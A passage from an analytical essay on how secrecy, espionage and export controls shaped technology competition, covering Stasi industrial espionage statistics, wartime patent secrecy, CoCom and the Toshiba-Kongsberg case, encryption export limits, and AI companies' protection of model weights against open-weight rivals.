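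Secrecy also had advantages. Lockheed flew its first prototype 20 months after signing the contract, in part because few auditors and procurement officers were allowed to know about it. Secrecy also kept Congress from interfering, but it meant that most elected representatives did not know what they were paying for. Arthur Kantrowitz had argued that freedom from outside criticism makes secret projects worse. In this case, a small team with competent managers seems to have used that freedom well, though DARPA and the Air Force also made Lockheed compete against Northrop and tested their designs.

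The officials kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams apart, with one useful exception. Lockheed had considered a flying wing, an aircraft without a separate body, for a surveillance project that went to Northrop. DARPA managers liked the idea and hinted that Northrop should consider it. Northrop chose another shape for that aircraft but later used a flying wing for the B-2. Under complete secrecy between the companies, Northrop would have missed one of its best ideas.

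### Where new weapons began

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared American and Soviet weapons development in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), using small battlefield nuclear weapons as his main case. He argued that American innovations usually began with scientists and military officers, who promoted a new technology, found allies and eventually persuaded senior officials and Congress to pay for it. In his account, secrecy and central control made it hard for their Soviet counterparts to promote new ideas. Soviet leaders usually acted after seeing a foreign development, and then committed enormous resources to matching it.

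The Soviet atomic bomb fits this pattern, since the crash programme began only after Hiroshima. The American stealth programme also fits, since Westwick traces it to mid-level technical managers at the Pentagon, not to presidents, generals or pilots. Sputnik is an exception, because Korolev had spent years pressing a reluctant government to let him launch a satellite before the Americans did.

Evangelista's comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from secrecy. The Soviet Union was more secretive than the United States, but it also had central planning, fewer independent sources of money and a government that punished people who caused trouble. Secrecy stops an engineer from hearing about a useful idea, but even if she hears about it, central planning may leave her factory without the money or permission to try it.

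Stealth helps separate the effect of openness from that of independent money. Soviet aircraft designers could read Ufimtsev's book, so secrecy did not keep them from using his theory. At Lockheed, Skunk Works managers thought the project too risky and refused to pay for a key experiment, but a manager elsewhere in the company saved it with discretionary money. A Soviet engineer whose superiors turned him down had few other places to ask for money. This suggests that independent money mattered more than openness for stealth, where much of the underlying science was public in both countries.

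Independent funding would not have stopped Soviet computing teams from duplicating each other's work, because they still would not have known what the other teams had already done.

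## Statistical studies of espionage and secrecy

Historians who study one project at a time cannot easily separate the effect of secrecy from those of money, talent and central planning. Economists have tried to separate them by comparing many industries, patents or companies. Their most detailed evidence on the Cold War comes from a catalogue that the Stasi, the East German secret police, kept of what its spies collected.

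### A catalogue of 189,725 items

When an informant in the West sent scientific or technical information, the Stasi entered it in a database with the date, the source's code name and a list of keywords. The database survived the end of the East German state by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to estimate how much espionage had helped East German industry. A draft with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the method at length, but some of its estimates are different.

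The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. Companies could also request material. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 informants delivered a chip and information on how to manufacture such circuits.

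Glitz and Meyersson assigned as many of the most common keywords as they could to 16 industries, and so matched 151,627 items to at least one industry. About 100,000 of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity in both Germanies. This is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, total factor productivity is

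*A* = *Y* / (*K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)),

where α is the weight given to capital, about a third in the draft. If two factories have the same machines and number of workers but one produces three times as much, its *A* is three times as high. Better technology can raise *A*, but so can better management or suppliers who deliver on time.

The gap between the two countries in industry *j* and year *t* is the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. The main equation explains how this gap changed over the following three years:

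gapⱼ,ₜ₊₃ − gapⱼ,ₜ = ρ·sⱼₜ + η·pⱼₜ − θ·gapⱼₜ + λⱼ + πₜ + εⱼₜ.

Here *s* is the number of items the Stasi had received about the industry in the previous three years, per million euros of East German output. *p* is West Germany's lead in patent applications, a rough measure of how much more research it was doing. The existing gap appears on the right because industries that are far behind can often catch up faster. The term λ allows for lasting differences between industries, π allows for events that affected every industry in a given year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

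A negative coefficient ρ means that espionage narrowed the gap. The 2017 draft estimated ρ at −0.049. Espionage typically varied by about 1.4 items per million euros of output across industries and years, so an increase of that size narrowed the gap by 0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The published estimate was 7.3 points, according to ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank.

### Did espionage cause the gains?

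The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. The equation would overstate the effect of espionage if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, and understate it if the Stasi concentrated on those that were falling behind.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this problem in two ways. They first used only the variation they could predict from informants who were already active in 1970, since the Stasi could not have placed those people in response to later events. They then examined what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Many had probably retired, changed jobs or feared arrest, which had little to do with the prospects of East German industry. The two methods gave estimates of −0.066 and −0.121, both larger in magnitude than the main estimate, although the differences could be due to chance.

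They also repeated the analysis for 18 other developed countries, none of which had received the Stasi's information. West Germany's productivity lead over these countries did not narrow in the industries the Stasi had spied on most. Within Germany, espionage was associated with faster growth in the East and had no measurable effect on growth in the West.

These checks make it fairly likely that espionage helped East German industry, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain. With only 16 industries, a few unusual ones can change the results substantially. When the draft used output per worker instead of total factor productivity, a test designed for small samples gave about a one in nine chance of such a strong result if espionage had no effect. The estimate based on departing informants changes sign over one-year periods, though departures are a poor guide to how much information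 arrived in any single year.

The main result also changed a lot before publication. In the draft, espionage had raised East German productivity by about 6.5 percent by the end of the period. In the published version, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes this as a gain of about 15 percent, which is the same result measured from the level without espionage (1/0.867 ≈ 1.15).

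### A large gain and a much larger gap

According to the 2017 draft, West German industry was still about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. East German industrial productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level. If it had been 13.3 percent lower, it would have been 30 percent of that level.

East German productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the draft's data. At that rate, the published gain from espionage equaled about nine years of growth. Closing the remaining gap with West Germany would have taken about 70 years, even if West German productivity had stopped growing.

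The same pattern appears in electronics, the industry the Stasi cared about most. West German productivity rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. By the draft's estimate, it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage. This fits the Soviet experience of copying Western computers and remaining years behind.

In *Out of Sight*, the historian Jonathan Zatlin disputes the Stasi's reputation for effectiveness. He uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable technology spies, to argue that the agency wasted considerable time and resources, and he doubts that its thefts narrowed the gap. This disagreement comes partly from different standards. East German electronics fell further behind, so the programme failed if its purpose was to catch up. But it may have prevented a worse decline, which is what Glitz and Meyersson tried to estimate.

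The Stasi's own figures give another reason to doubt the economists' estimate. The head of its science and technology section put the benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s. The 2017 draft estimated 7.3 billion West German marks for 1988, when the unofficial exchange rate was about 4.4 East German marks to one West German mark. Intelligence services usually exaggerate their usefulness, so it is odd that the economists' estimate was so much higher. The Stasi may have missed gains that spread from one factory to another, or the economists' equation may count improvements that had other causes as benefits of espionage.

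### Which information helped, and whom

Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have made little difference. From 1980 its evaluators graded many items from one to five. They called only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable", but these account for most of the estimated benefit. The table gives estimates from the draft, where a more negative number means that each item narrowed the gap more.

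| Items or industries | Change in the gap for each extra item per million euros of output |
|---|---|
| All items, all industries | −0.049 |
| Items graded "very valuable" | −4.0 |
| Quarter of industries closest to West German productivity | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Quarter furthest behind | −0.032, which could be due to chance |

The grades did not consistently predict how useful an item would be. Items graded "valuable", one step below the top, had no clear effect, while those graded as low value seemed to help. The result for the best items is therefore more believable than the exact ranking. If that result is right, an organisation could protect most of the value of its secrets by guarding a small fraction of them. It would have to know in advance which ones mattered, however, and the Stasi's evaluators often could not tell even with the documents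 in front of them.

An item was worth about 12 times as much to the industries closest to the West German level as to those furthest behind, presumably because East German engineers in the stronger industries had more of the skills and equipment needed to use it. Soviet nuclear physicists had a similar advantage when they read American reports. Secrecy therefore delays a capable rival more than a weak one, unless the capable rival can quickly find the same information on its own.

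Espionage also reduced East Germany's own inventive work. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and an East German company could hardly patent something it had copied. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, drawing on the Stasi's files, also argued that East Germany's own innovation suffered as the country put more resources into stealing technology.

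The draft used this result to estimate that, if the spies had sent nothing, East German industry would have done more research of its own and made up for roughly a quarter of the loss. Simple estimates of what a country gained by spying therefore overstate what it would have lost under perfect secrecy, because they leave out this extra research.

### What productivity leaves out

These estimates cover 16 civilian industries and exclude defence and aerospace, so most military gains would not appear in them, even though "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the Stasi's database. Any Soviet gains from information that the Stasi passed on to Moscow would not appear either, because the figures are East German.

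East Germany was also unusually well placed to spy. Its agents spoke the same language as their targets, and early on many crossed the border among ordinary migrants. Western trade restrictions blocked many legal ways of getting technology, which made theft more attractive. A country that can buy the machines, hire the engineers and read the journals would probably gain less from the same number of stolen documents.

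Glitz and Meyersson measured something close to what East Germany might have lost if West German secrecy had been perfect. They did not measure how such secrecy would have harmed West Germany. Its companies would have had to watch their employees more closely and share less with one another, and its universities might have had to turn away students.

### American patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications that officials thought important to the war. The inventors could not disclose their work or apply for patents abroad. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) reports that the orders fell most heavily on fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them at once when the war ended.

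Comparing secret patents from different years is a better test of secrecy's effects than comparing them with ordinary patents, because officials had picked the inventions they considered most important for secrecy. Applications filed in 1940 could remain secret for about five years, while those filed in 1945 became public within months. Later patents cited the secret inventions from 1945 about 15 percent more often than those from 1940, according to ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019). This suggests that longer secrecy left other inventors with less to build on, although inventions from the beginning and end of the war may also have differed in other ways.

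The difference is far smaller than the 135 percent rise in citations after Bell began licensing the transistor. But Bell also taught other companies how to use its invention, which lifting a secrecy order does not do. Gross found that the orders also restricted the commercial use of inventions. A company could hardly sell or license an invention it could not describe.

Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, also found that companies that had received secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The break-even model assumed that secrecy slows its owner only while it lasts. If Gross is right, some of the slowdown can continue for 15 years after the secrets are out, so even a short period of secrecy may set its owner back more than the model implies.

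A shift in patenting does not necessarily mean that these companies invented less. Some may have invented just as much in other fields, or kept working in the same field and held the results as trade secrets. The 15 percent difference in citations also cannot be used as the model's annual slowdown, because citations measure how often people built on particular inventions, not how fast a whole field advanced.

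Gross concluded that the secrecy orders had probably kept sensitive technology out of public view. This does not show that they delayed Germany or Japan, whose scientists could have found the same things independently or been unable to use them. The setting was also unusual because most American factories were already producing for the war. An electronics company under a secrecy order in 1943 lost few civilian sales because it was making few civilian products, but the same order in 1955 could have made it lose a market.

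### What secrecy cost the Soviet state

*Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) uses Soviet archives to examine how secrecy affected the highly secretive Soviet state's ability to get things done. The economic historian Mark Harrison thinks secrecy helped Soviet leaders in some ways, because they could act decisively without answering to an informed public, but it also had substantial drawbacks.

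Harrison uses paperwork as one measure of the burden of secrecy. Officials had to register secret documents and account for where they were. The registers were secret too, so officials had to account for them as well. Harrison used records of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania to study how much of this work there was. He found that most officials followed the rules most of the time, so the rules created work in practice.

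Secrecy also made ordinary business difficult. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union became increasingly secretive about its labour camps and treated their locations as state secrets. A camp had to give an address to order supplies, which risked revealing where it was. Officials spent years working around the problem without solving it.

Secrecy also affected who got which job. The KGB vetted people for work that involved secrets and could exclude them because of their family or past. Harrison and a colleague suggested that this may have kept talented people out of important posts. This is plausible but hard to measure, since the archives cannot show how well the rejected candidates would have done.

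*Secret Leviathan* describes a trade-off in which secrecy made the Communist regime safer, but beyond some point more of it made the state less capable (Harrison). Secrecy hid the harm it caused, and the leaders themselves were often badly informed, so they could not easily tell when they had gone too far.

This evidence supports the CIA's view that compartmentalization held back Soviet computing, but it does not show by how much. Much Soviet secrecy existed to keep the Party in power rather than to protect technology from foreigners, and a country that classified only its weapons designs would avoid most of this harm. Secrecy also probably hurt ordinary factories more than the bomb and space projects, which had top priority.

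### Theft from American companies since the 1990s

The theft of a technology can also hurt the company that developed it. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against American companies, more than twice as many as either of two studies from 2024 used. China was the intended beneficiary in 79 percent of the cases. The spies succeeded in 126 cases and failed in 38.

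Kao and Tadepalli compared companies that were victims of espionage with others in the same narrowly defined industry, before and after the espionage began. The victims' revenue fell by about 40 percent within five years relative to the others. Their research spending fell by a similar amount, though more gradually, and that estimate is less certain.

The companies in the failed cases did not decline, which suggests that spies were not simply choosing companies that were about to decline. In one such case, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. The difference between companies in the failed and successful cases was clear for revenue but not for research spending.

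This is good evidence that the thefts did some of the damage, but a company with weak security may be badly run in other ways and decline for those reasons. The cases also include only thefts that somebody detected and made public. Kao and Tadepalli warn that undetected thefts may be very different, so the 40 percent figure should not be applied to every stolen file.

Their result contrasts with the German one. East German espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because East and West German companies mostly sold in separate markets. A Chinese competitor, however, can use a stolen design, or even a price list, to take an American company's customers, leaving the company less money for research. In an open market, secrecy can therefore help a company's own research as well as delay its rivals, but this benefit must be weighed against the ways secrecy slows progress.

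The evidence on whole industries is weaker. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 percent over ten years. But Chinese exports rose even where the spies had failed, so something besides espionage was probably changing these markets. Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that successful theft increased China's share of world exports.

The victims also did not become noticeably more secretive. They continued to patent with foreign inventors, hire Chinese graduates in science and engineering, and do business in China. They may have decided that cutting these ties would cost more than another theft, or may not have thought about it much.

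The loss of revenue was greatest in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that companies in these industries depend on a few established technologies, while companies in faster-moving ones soon replace whatever a spy has taken. They acknowledge that companies in low-research industries may also have thinner profits, or be less able to invent a replacement.

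## The record of Western export controls

Soviet-bloc spies sought many products that Western companies sold openly elsewhere, because Western governments had banned their sale to the East. A company could advertise a controlled computer, publish its manual and ship thousands to other customers. Export controls therefore hid much less from a country's own engineers than classification did, but one dishonest seller could defeat them.

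### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and by the 1980s included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. It operated without a treaty. Wrubel (1989) explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that it was a "gentlemen's agreement" whose decisions were not legally binding.

CoCom's members kept one list of munitions, one of nuclear goods and one of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list caused most of the arguments. CoCom kept all three secret, though exporters could work out much of their contents from the lists their own governments published.

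A company that wanted to sell a listed product to a Communist country applied to its own government. Governments could approve the less sensitive dual-use goods themselves. For the rest, they had to ask CoCom for an exception, and any member could block the sale. All members also had to agree to new restrictions, so the member least worried about selling a product could keep it off the list.

Each country enforced the rules through its own customs officers, police and courts. CoCom had about a dozen staff and could not punish anyone. The US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 officials, while Norway had six people overseeing export licences.

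A government could also sell without asking CoCom for permission. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. American officials first refused, then changed their minds because France was already selling similar machines there. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom turned the company down.

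The United States had even less success when it acted without its allies' agreement. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and President Reagan gave up within months. *The Crumbling Embargo*, a study of machinery exports to the Soviet Union, calls the episode an embarrassing display of economic impotence.

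### Products, production machines and know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that US export controls should focus less on finished goods, except those of direct military value, and more on manufacturing know-how and production machinery. The trouble Soviet factories had in copying chips is consistent with this argument.

The advice proved hard to follow. In *Balancing the National Interest*, the 1987 National Academies panel that examined Soviet copying also reviewed the whole control system. It judged that tighter controls had been necessary but that the government was now in danger of "overcorrecting". One chapter of the book, *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, explains that officials could not agree on which technologies were "critical". The Pentagon's list of them ran to 800 pages.

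Officials spent much of their time on unimportant sales. Ninety percent of licence applications were for exports to non-Communist countries, and a third of those covered items that CoCom members could sell even to the Soviet bloc without asking the committee. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

Personal computers were nearly impossible to control because so many companies made them, but supercomputers were easier. Lew Allen, the retired general who chaired the NAS panel, named supercomputers in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* as one of the few products the United States could control alone.

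Machine tools fell between these extremes, because several countries made good ones but only a few companies made the best. In 1961 the United States blocked an American company from selling the Soviet Union grinders for miniature ball bearings, a part used in missile guidance systems. It approved a much larger order in 1972. Critics later blamed that sale for making Soviet missiles more accurate, but they never showed how much the grinders contributed, and the Soviet Union had already built a large missile force without them.

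### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers. A propeller makes noise when its blades change the water pressure enough to form bubbles, and when they cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Accurately shaped blades are quieter, but cutting their complicated curves requires a computer-controlled milling machine that can move along or around several axes at once.

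According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union learned from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, which agreed to supply four nine-axis machines. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers to guide them. The Christian Science Monitor put the contract at $17 million.

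CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so the companies lied to their governments. They said the machines had two axes and were for a civilian site in Leningrad. Some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard there. Japanese officials did not notice that Toshiba Machine shipped a different model from the one on the export permit. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, each with five axes.

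Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager exposed the violation in December 1985 by writing to CoCom after he failed to get money for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by one of the agency's analysts, says that Japan rejected American complaints twice in 1986, the second time relying on information from Toshiba itself. Japan admitted the violation in 1987, after American newspapers had reported it.

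Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Communist countries for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

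### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but from only ten miles away after it.

The dates don't fit these claims well. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter in the late 1970s, when the Victor III class entered service. The first of the much quieter Akula class was launched in 1984, soon after the nine-axis machines arrived. If the machines had saved seven to ten years, the Soviet Union could not have made comparable propellers on its own until the 1990s, which seems unlikely given its earlier progress. Its designers were also reducing noise in other ways, such as mounting machinery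 on flexible supports and covering hulls with sound-absorbing tiles.

American officials first thought the nine-axis machines were making submarine propellers, but later decided that the five-axis machines were making them and that the larger ones were for aircraft carriers. The CIA analyst wrote that many people in the Defense Department had leaked intelligence on the case to argue for more spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology, so they had a reason to make the damage sound as large as possible.

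The machines were probably still useful. Soviet buyers had gone to a lot of trouble to get them, and a shipyard that can make one quiet propeller slowly by hand may need better tools to make dozens. But no public measurement separates the effect of the propellers from that of the other improvements, because the navies that could make such a measurement keep their recordings secret.

### What the controls cost the United States

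The 1987 panel hired a consultant, William Finan, to estimate the economic cost of American controls. He estimated that they cost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same rules in the same way, so it mostly measured the cost of being stricter and slower than America's allies, not the cost of having controls at all.

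| Cost in 1985 | Billions of dollars | How Finan estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 | Loss rate for scientific instruments, adjusted for other goods and destinations |
| Lost exports to Communist countries | 1.4 | Half the usual American market share |
| Administration | 0.5 | Survey of companies |
| Lower research spending | 0.5 | Usual share of revenue spent on research |
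| Licences refused | 0.5 | Government records |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | Usual profit rate on the lost sales |

The largest figure depends on an accidental experiment. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half the categories of analytic instruments it had controlled, such as laboratory equipment containing microprocessors. Exports rose to about 7 percent above what Finan would otherwise have expected. Eight months later the department restored many of the controls, and exports fell to 12 percent below the expected level. Finan took 10 percent as the normal loss and applied it to individually licensed exports of all kinds to most CoCom countries. He assumed higher rates for some other destinations and lower ones for goods under looser licences.

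For trade with the Communist bloc, he assumed that American companies could have won half of their usual 20 percent share of a $14.4 billion market:

0.5 × 0.20 × $14.4 billion ≈ $1.4 billion.

This is thin evidence for a national total. Buyers of aircraft or computers may respond to delays differently from buyers of laboratory instruments. The total also counts some money twice, because the lost research spending and profits would have come out of the same lost sales. But Finan left out long-term damage, such as customers who switched permanently to foreign suppliers. The panel published his figures but said it had not based its recommendations on them.

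In *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, Lichenstein (1987) argued that companies were exaggerating their losses, because the government had refused licences on security grounds for less than 0.03 percent of exports in 1984. But most of the losses Finan estimated came from customers who went elsewhere to avoid delays and uncertainty, and the refusal rate doesn't include those lost sales. In one case, the government took 910 days to approve the sale of a $450,000 instrument to an East European medical institute. Meanwhile, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc.

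A better objection is that a lost sale costs the country less than the sale's full value, because the workers and factories can make something else, though usually something less valuable. The economist Craig Elwell suggested in *Export Controls* (2000) that the real loss is probably 5 to 35 percent of the lost exports. With Finan's figure of $7.3 billion in lost exports, that would be roughly $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion a year, not counting any effect on long-term growth.

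The Pentagon had tried to estimate the benefits in 1985. It picked 79 militarily important cases from about 2,000 mostly rejected applications to export to the Soviet bloc. Its experts judged that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years and cost the West slightly more than that in extra defence spending. They did not check whether the Soviet Union could have used the exports or bought the same things elsewhere. The panel asked for the supporting data but did not get it.

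The two estimates are too weak to weigh against each other, but both suggest that the controls were much too broad. The benefits the Pentagon found came from a small fraction of the cases, and Finan calculated that 94 percent of licensed trade was in goods below the highest level of military importance. The panel reported in January 1987, a few months before the Toshiba story broke. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the reformers lost momentum because of the scandal.

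Finan's figures also suggest that export controls slowed American research much less than classification would have. He estimated that controls reduced research spending by 1 to 2 percent in the five industries most affected. If progress slowed by the same percentage, the earlier break-even model implies that a two-year delay to the Soviet Union would have been worthwhile for at least a century. That result is surely too favourable to controls, because spending is a poor measure of progress and companies that lose production also lose what they would have learned from it. But American engineers could still read about a controlled computer, buy it and improve on it.

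### Controls on what scientists could say

This advantage disappears when controls cover knowledge itself. American rules could treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation took place in the United States. In 1980 the government told the organisers of a conference on computer memory that they needed a licence to admit scientists from Communist countries. Wallerstein recounts that in August 1982 the Defense Department intervened less than ten days before an optics conference in San Diego, and that more than 150 of the 626 conference papers were withdrawn.

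By then the National Academies had set up a panel under the physicist Dale Corson to find out how much technology was leaking through universities. The Defense Department helped pay for it, and intelligence agencies gave its members secret briefings. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that universities and open science were responsible for "very little" of the leakage. Intelligence officials thought that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations collected about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations accounted for most of the rest.

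The panel found no specific case in which information from an American university had damaged national security. Its evidence was incomplete, because the government had begun studying the problem systematically only in late 1981 and hardly anyone could trace an idea from an American laboratory to a Soviet weapon. Many panel members worked for universities, but the panel also included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former head of Pentagon research, and the intelligence agencies had every reason to show it any damaging case they had.

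The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or was a dual-use technology involving production methods.
- It would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources had equally secure controls.

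Even then, if the work did not need classification, the government could do little more than keep certain foreigners off a project and ask for 60 days to comment on a paper. The university would still decide whether to publish. The panel worried less about papers than about visitors who worked in a laboratory for a long time and could pick up tacit knowledge.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work. This was simpler than Corson's proposal because it left no middle category between open and classified research. But it made an exception for restrictions in existing laws, including the export control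 laws.

### Encryption after the knowledge was public

American export law treated encryption software as a weapon until the late 1990s. From 1992 the government readily let companies export ordinary software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, which had too many possible values for anyone to search.

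Foreigners could get strong encryption despite export controls, because the methods had been in academic journals since the 1970s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with printed computer code, which anyone who bought the book abroad could type in, but refused permission to export a disk containing the same code.

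The US government relaxed the limits in stages and in January 2000 allowed the export of most commercial encryption. Until then, the limits had probably helped the NSA somewhat, because most people use their software's default settings. But someone with a serious secret could install PGP, so the limits mainly exposed people who were not trying to hide anything.

Many Americans also used the weaker export version of a browser, often because it was easier to download. Programmers had built the short export keys into web software so that American and foreign versions could communicate, and many never removed them after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers revealed the FREAK attack, which tricked browsers and websites into using these old keys. An attacker could then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a quarter of secure web servers, including the one for the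 NSA's public website, still accepted the short keys.

### How much time the controls bought

The evidence that CoCom worked is weaker than the agreement among recent writers suggests. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, calls Soviet lobbying against the controls perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they were effective. The lobbying shows that Soviet officials wanted the goods, but not how many years the Soviet Union lost without them.

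Soviet documents allow a rough estimate for single items. The Soviet Union met about a third of its requests for Western technology each year, and intelligence sources thought it paid at least twice the market price for what it bought illegally. If every request had the same one in three chance each year, the average wait would be

1 ÷ (1/3) = 3 years.

Some of this delay was unrelated to export controls, since many requests were for military documents that no company would have sold. A three-year wait for one item also did not delay a whole weapon by three years if engineers could work on something else in the meantime.

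Blocking sales of production machines might have delayed the Soviets longer. If Western chipmaking equipment cut the West's lead by as much as the CIA thought, keeping all of it from the Soviet Union might have preserved up to six years of that lead. The true figure is probably lower, because other experts disputed the CIA's estimate and Soviet engineers would have built some machines themselves.

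Finished products often made less difference because Soviet organisations used them badly. In a 1975 survey cited by AFSA, 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Russian chipmakers also failed to catch up after CoCom closed in 1994, although the collapse of the Russian economy would have held them back in any case.

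Buyers of production machines also remained dependent on the seller. The Soviet contract for the propeller machines included five years of service and spare parts, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install the first four. If the governments had discovered the sale early enough, they could have blocked the engineers' trips and the shipments of parts.

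## Secrecy, leaks and leads in AI today

The Soviet shipyard had the propeller machines, but customers of the leading American AI companies usually don't get the models themselves. They send requests over the internet to a model on the company's computers and receive only its answers. The company keeps the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

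### What AI companies keep secret

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators in April 2026 that finished models are AI companies' "crown jewels" (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Someone who stole a model's weights would have its abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief could also modify the model and build on it.

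Training methods are much easier to carry away. A useful method may fit in a single sentence, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Chip designs are less useful to a thief, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, owns nearly all the factories that can make the most advanced chips.

| Secret | What it consists of | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of several terabytes | A working model, given the computers to run it |
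| Training methods | Designs, procedures and practical tips, some only a sentence long | Faster or cheaper training of its own models |
| Training data | Trillions of words, plus smaller sets of chosen examples and ratings | Better material to train on |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Test results and demonstrations | Knowledge that something is possible |
| Safety findings | Tests of risks and of the methods for controlling them | Safer models, or a weakness that nobody has fixed |

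Toner wants companies to disclose more about the abilities and safety of their models, including how far they have automated their own research. She thinks most of this information would help competitors little. A company could give the most sensitive parts only to the government, or let an outside auditor examine them on its premises. But a test result can sometimes help a rival a lot. After the December 2026 announcement about encryption, outsiders began guessing at the weaknesses from very little information.

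Companies also keep secrets to make money, and this motive is often hard to separate from their concern about misuse. In March 2023 OpenAI left the size and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

An AI company that charges far more than a competitor needs to stay ahead of it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both could reliably solve. Claude cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times DeepSeek's $0.28.

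In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of the open-source software maker Mozilla argued that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models if they did not see them as serious competition. The companies may well fear the competition, but open-weight models also raise real safety concerns. AISI explains that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can often remove its safeguards.

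### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to about nine months. Part of the disagreement is about how to define it.

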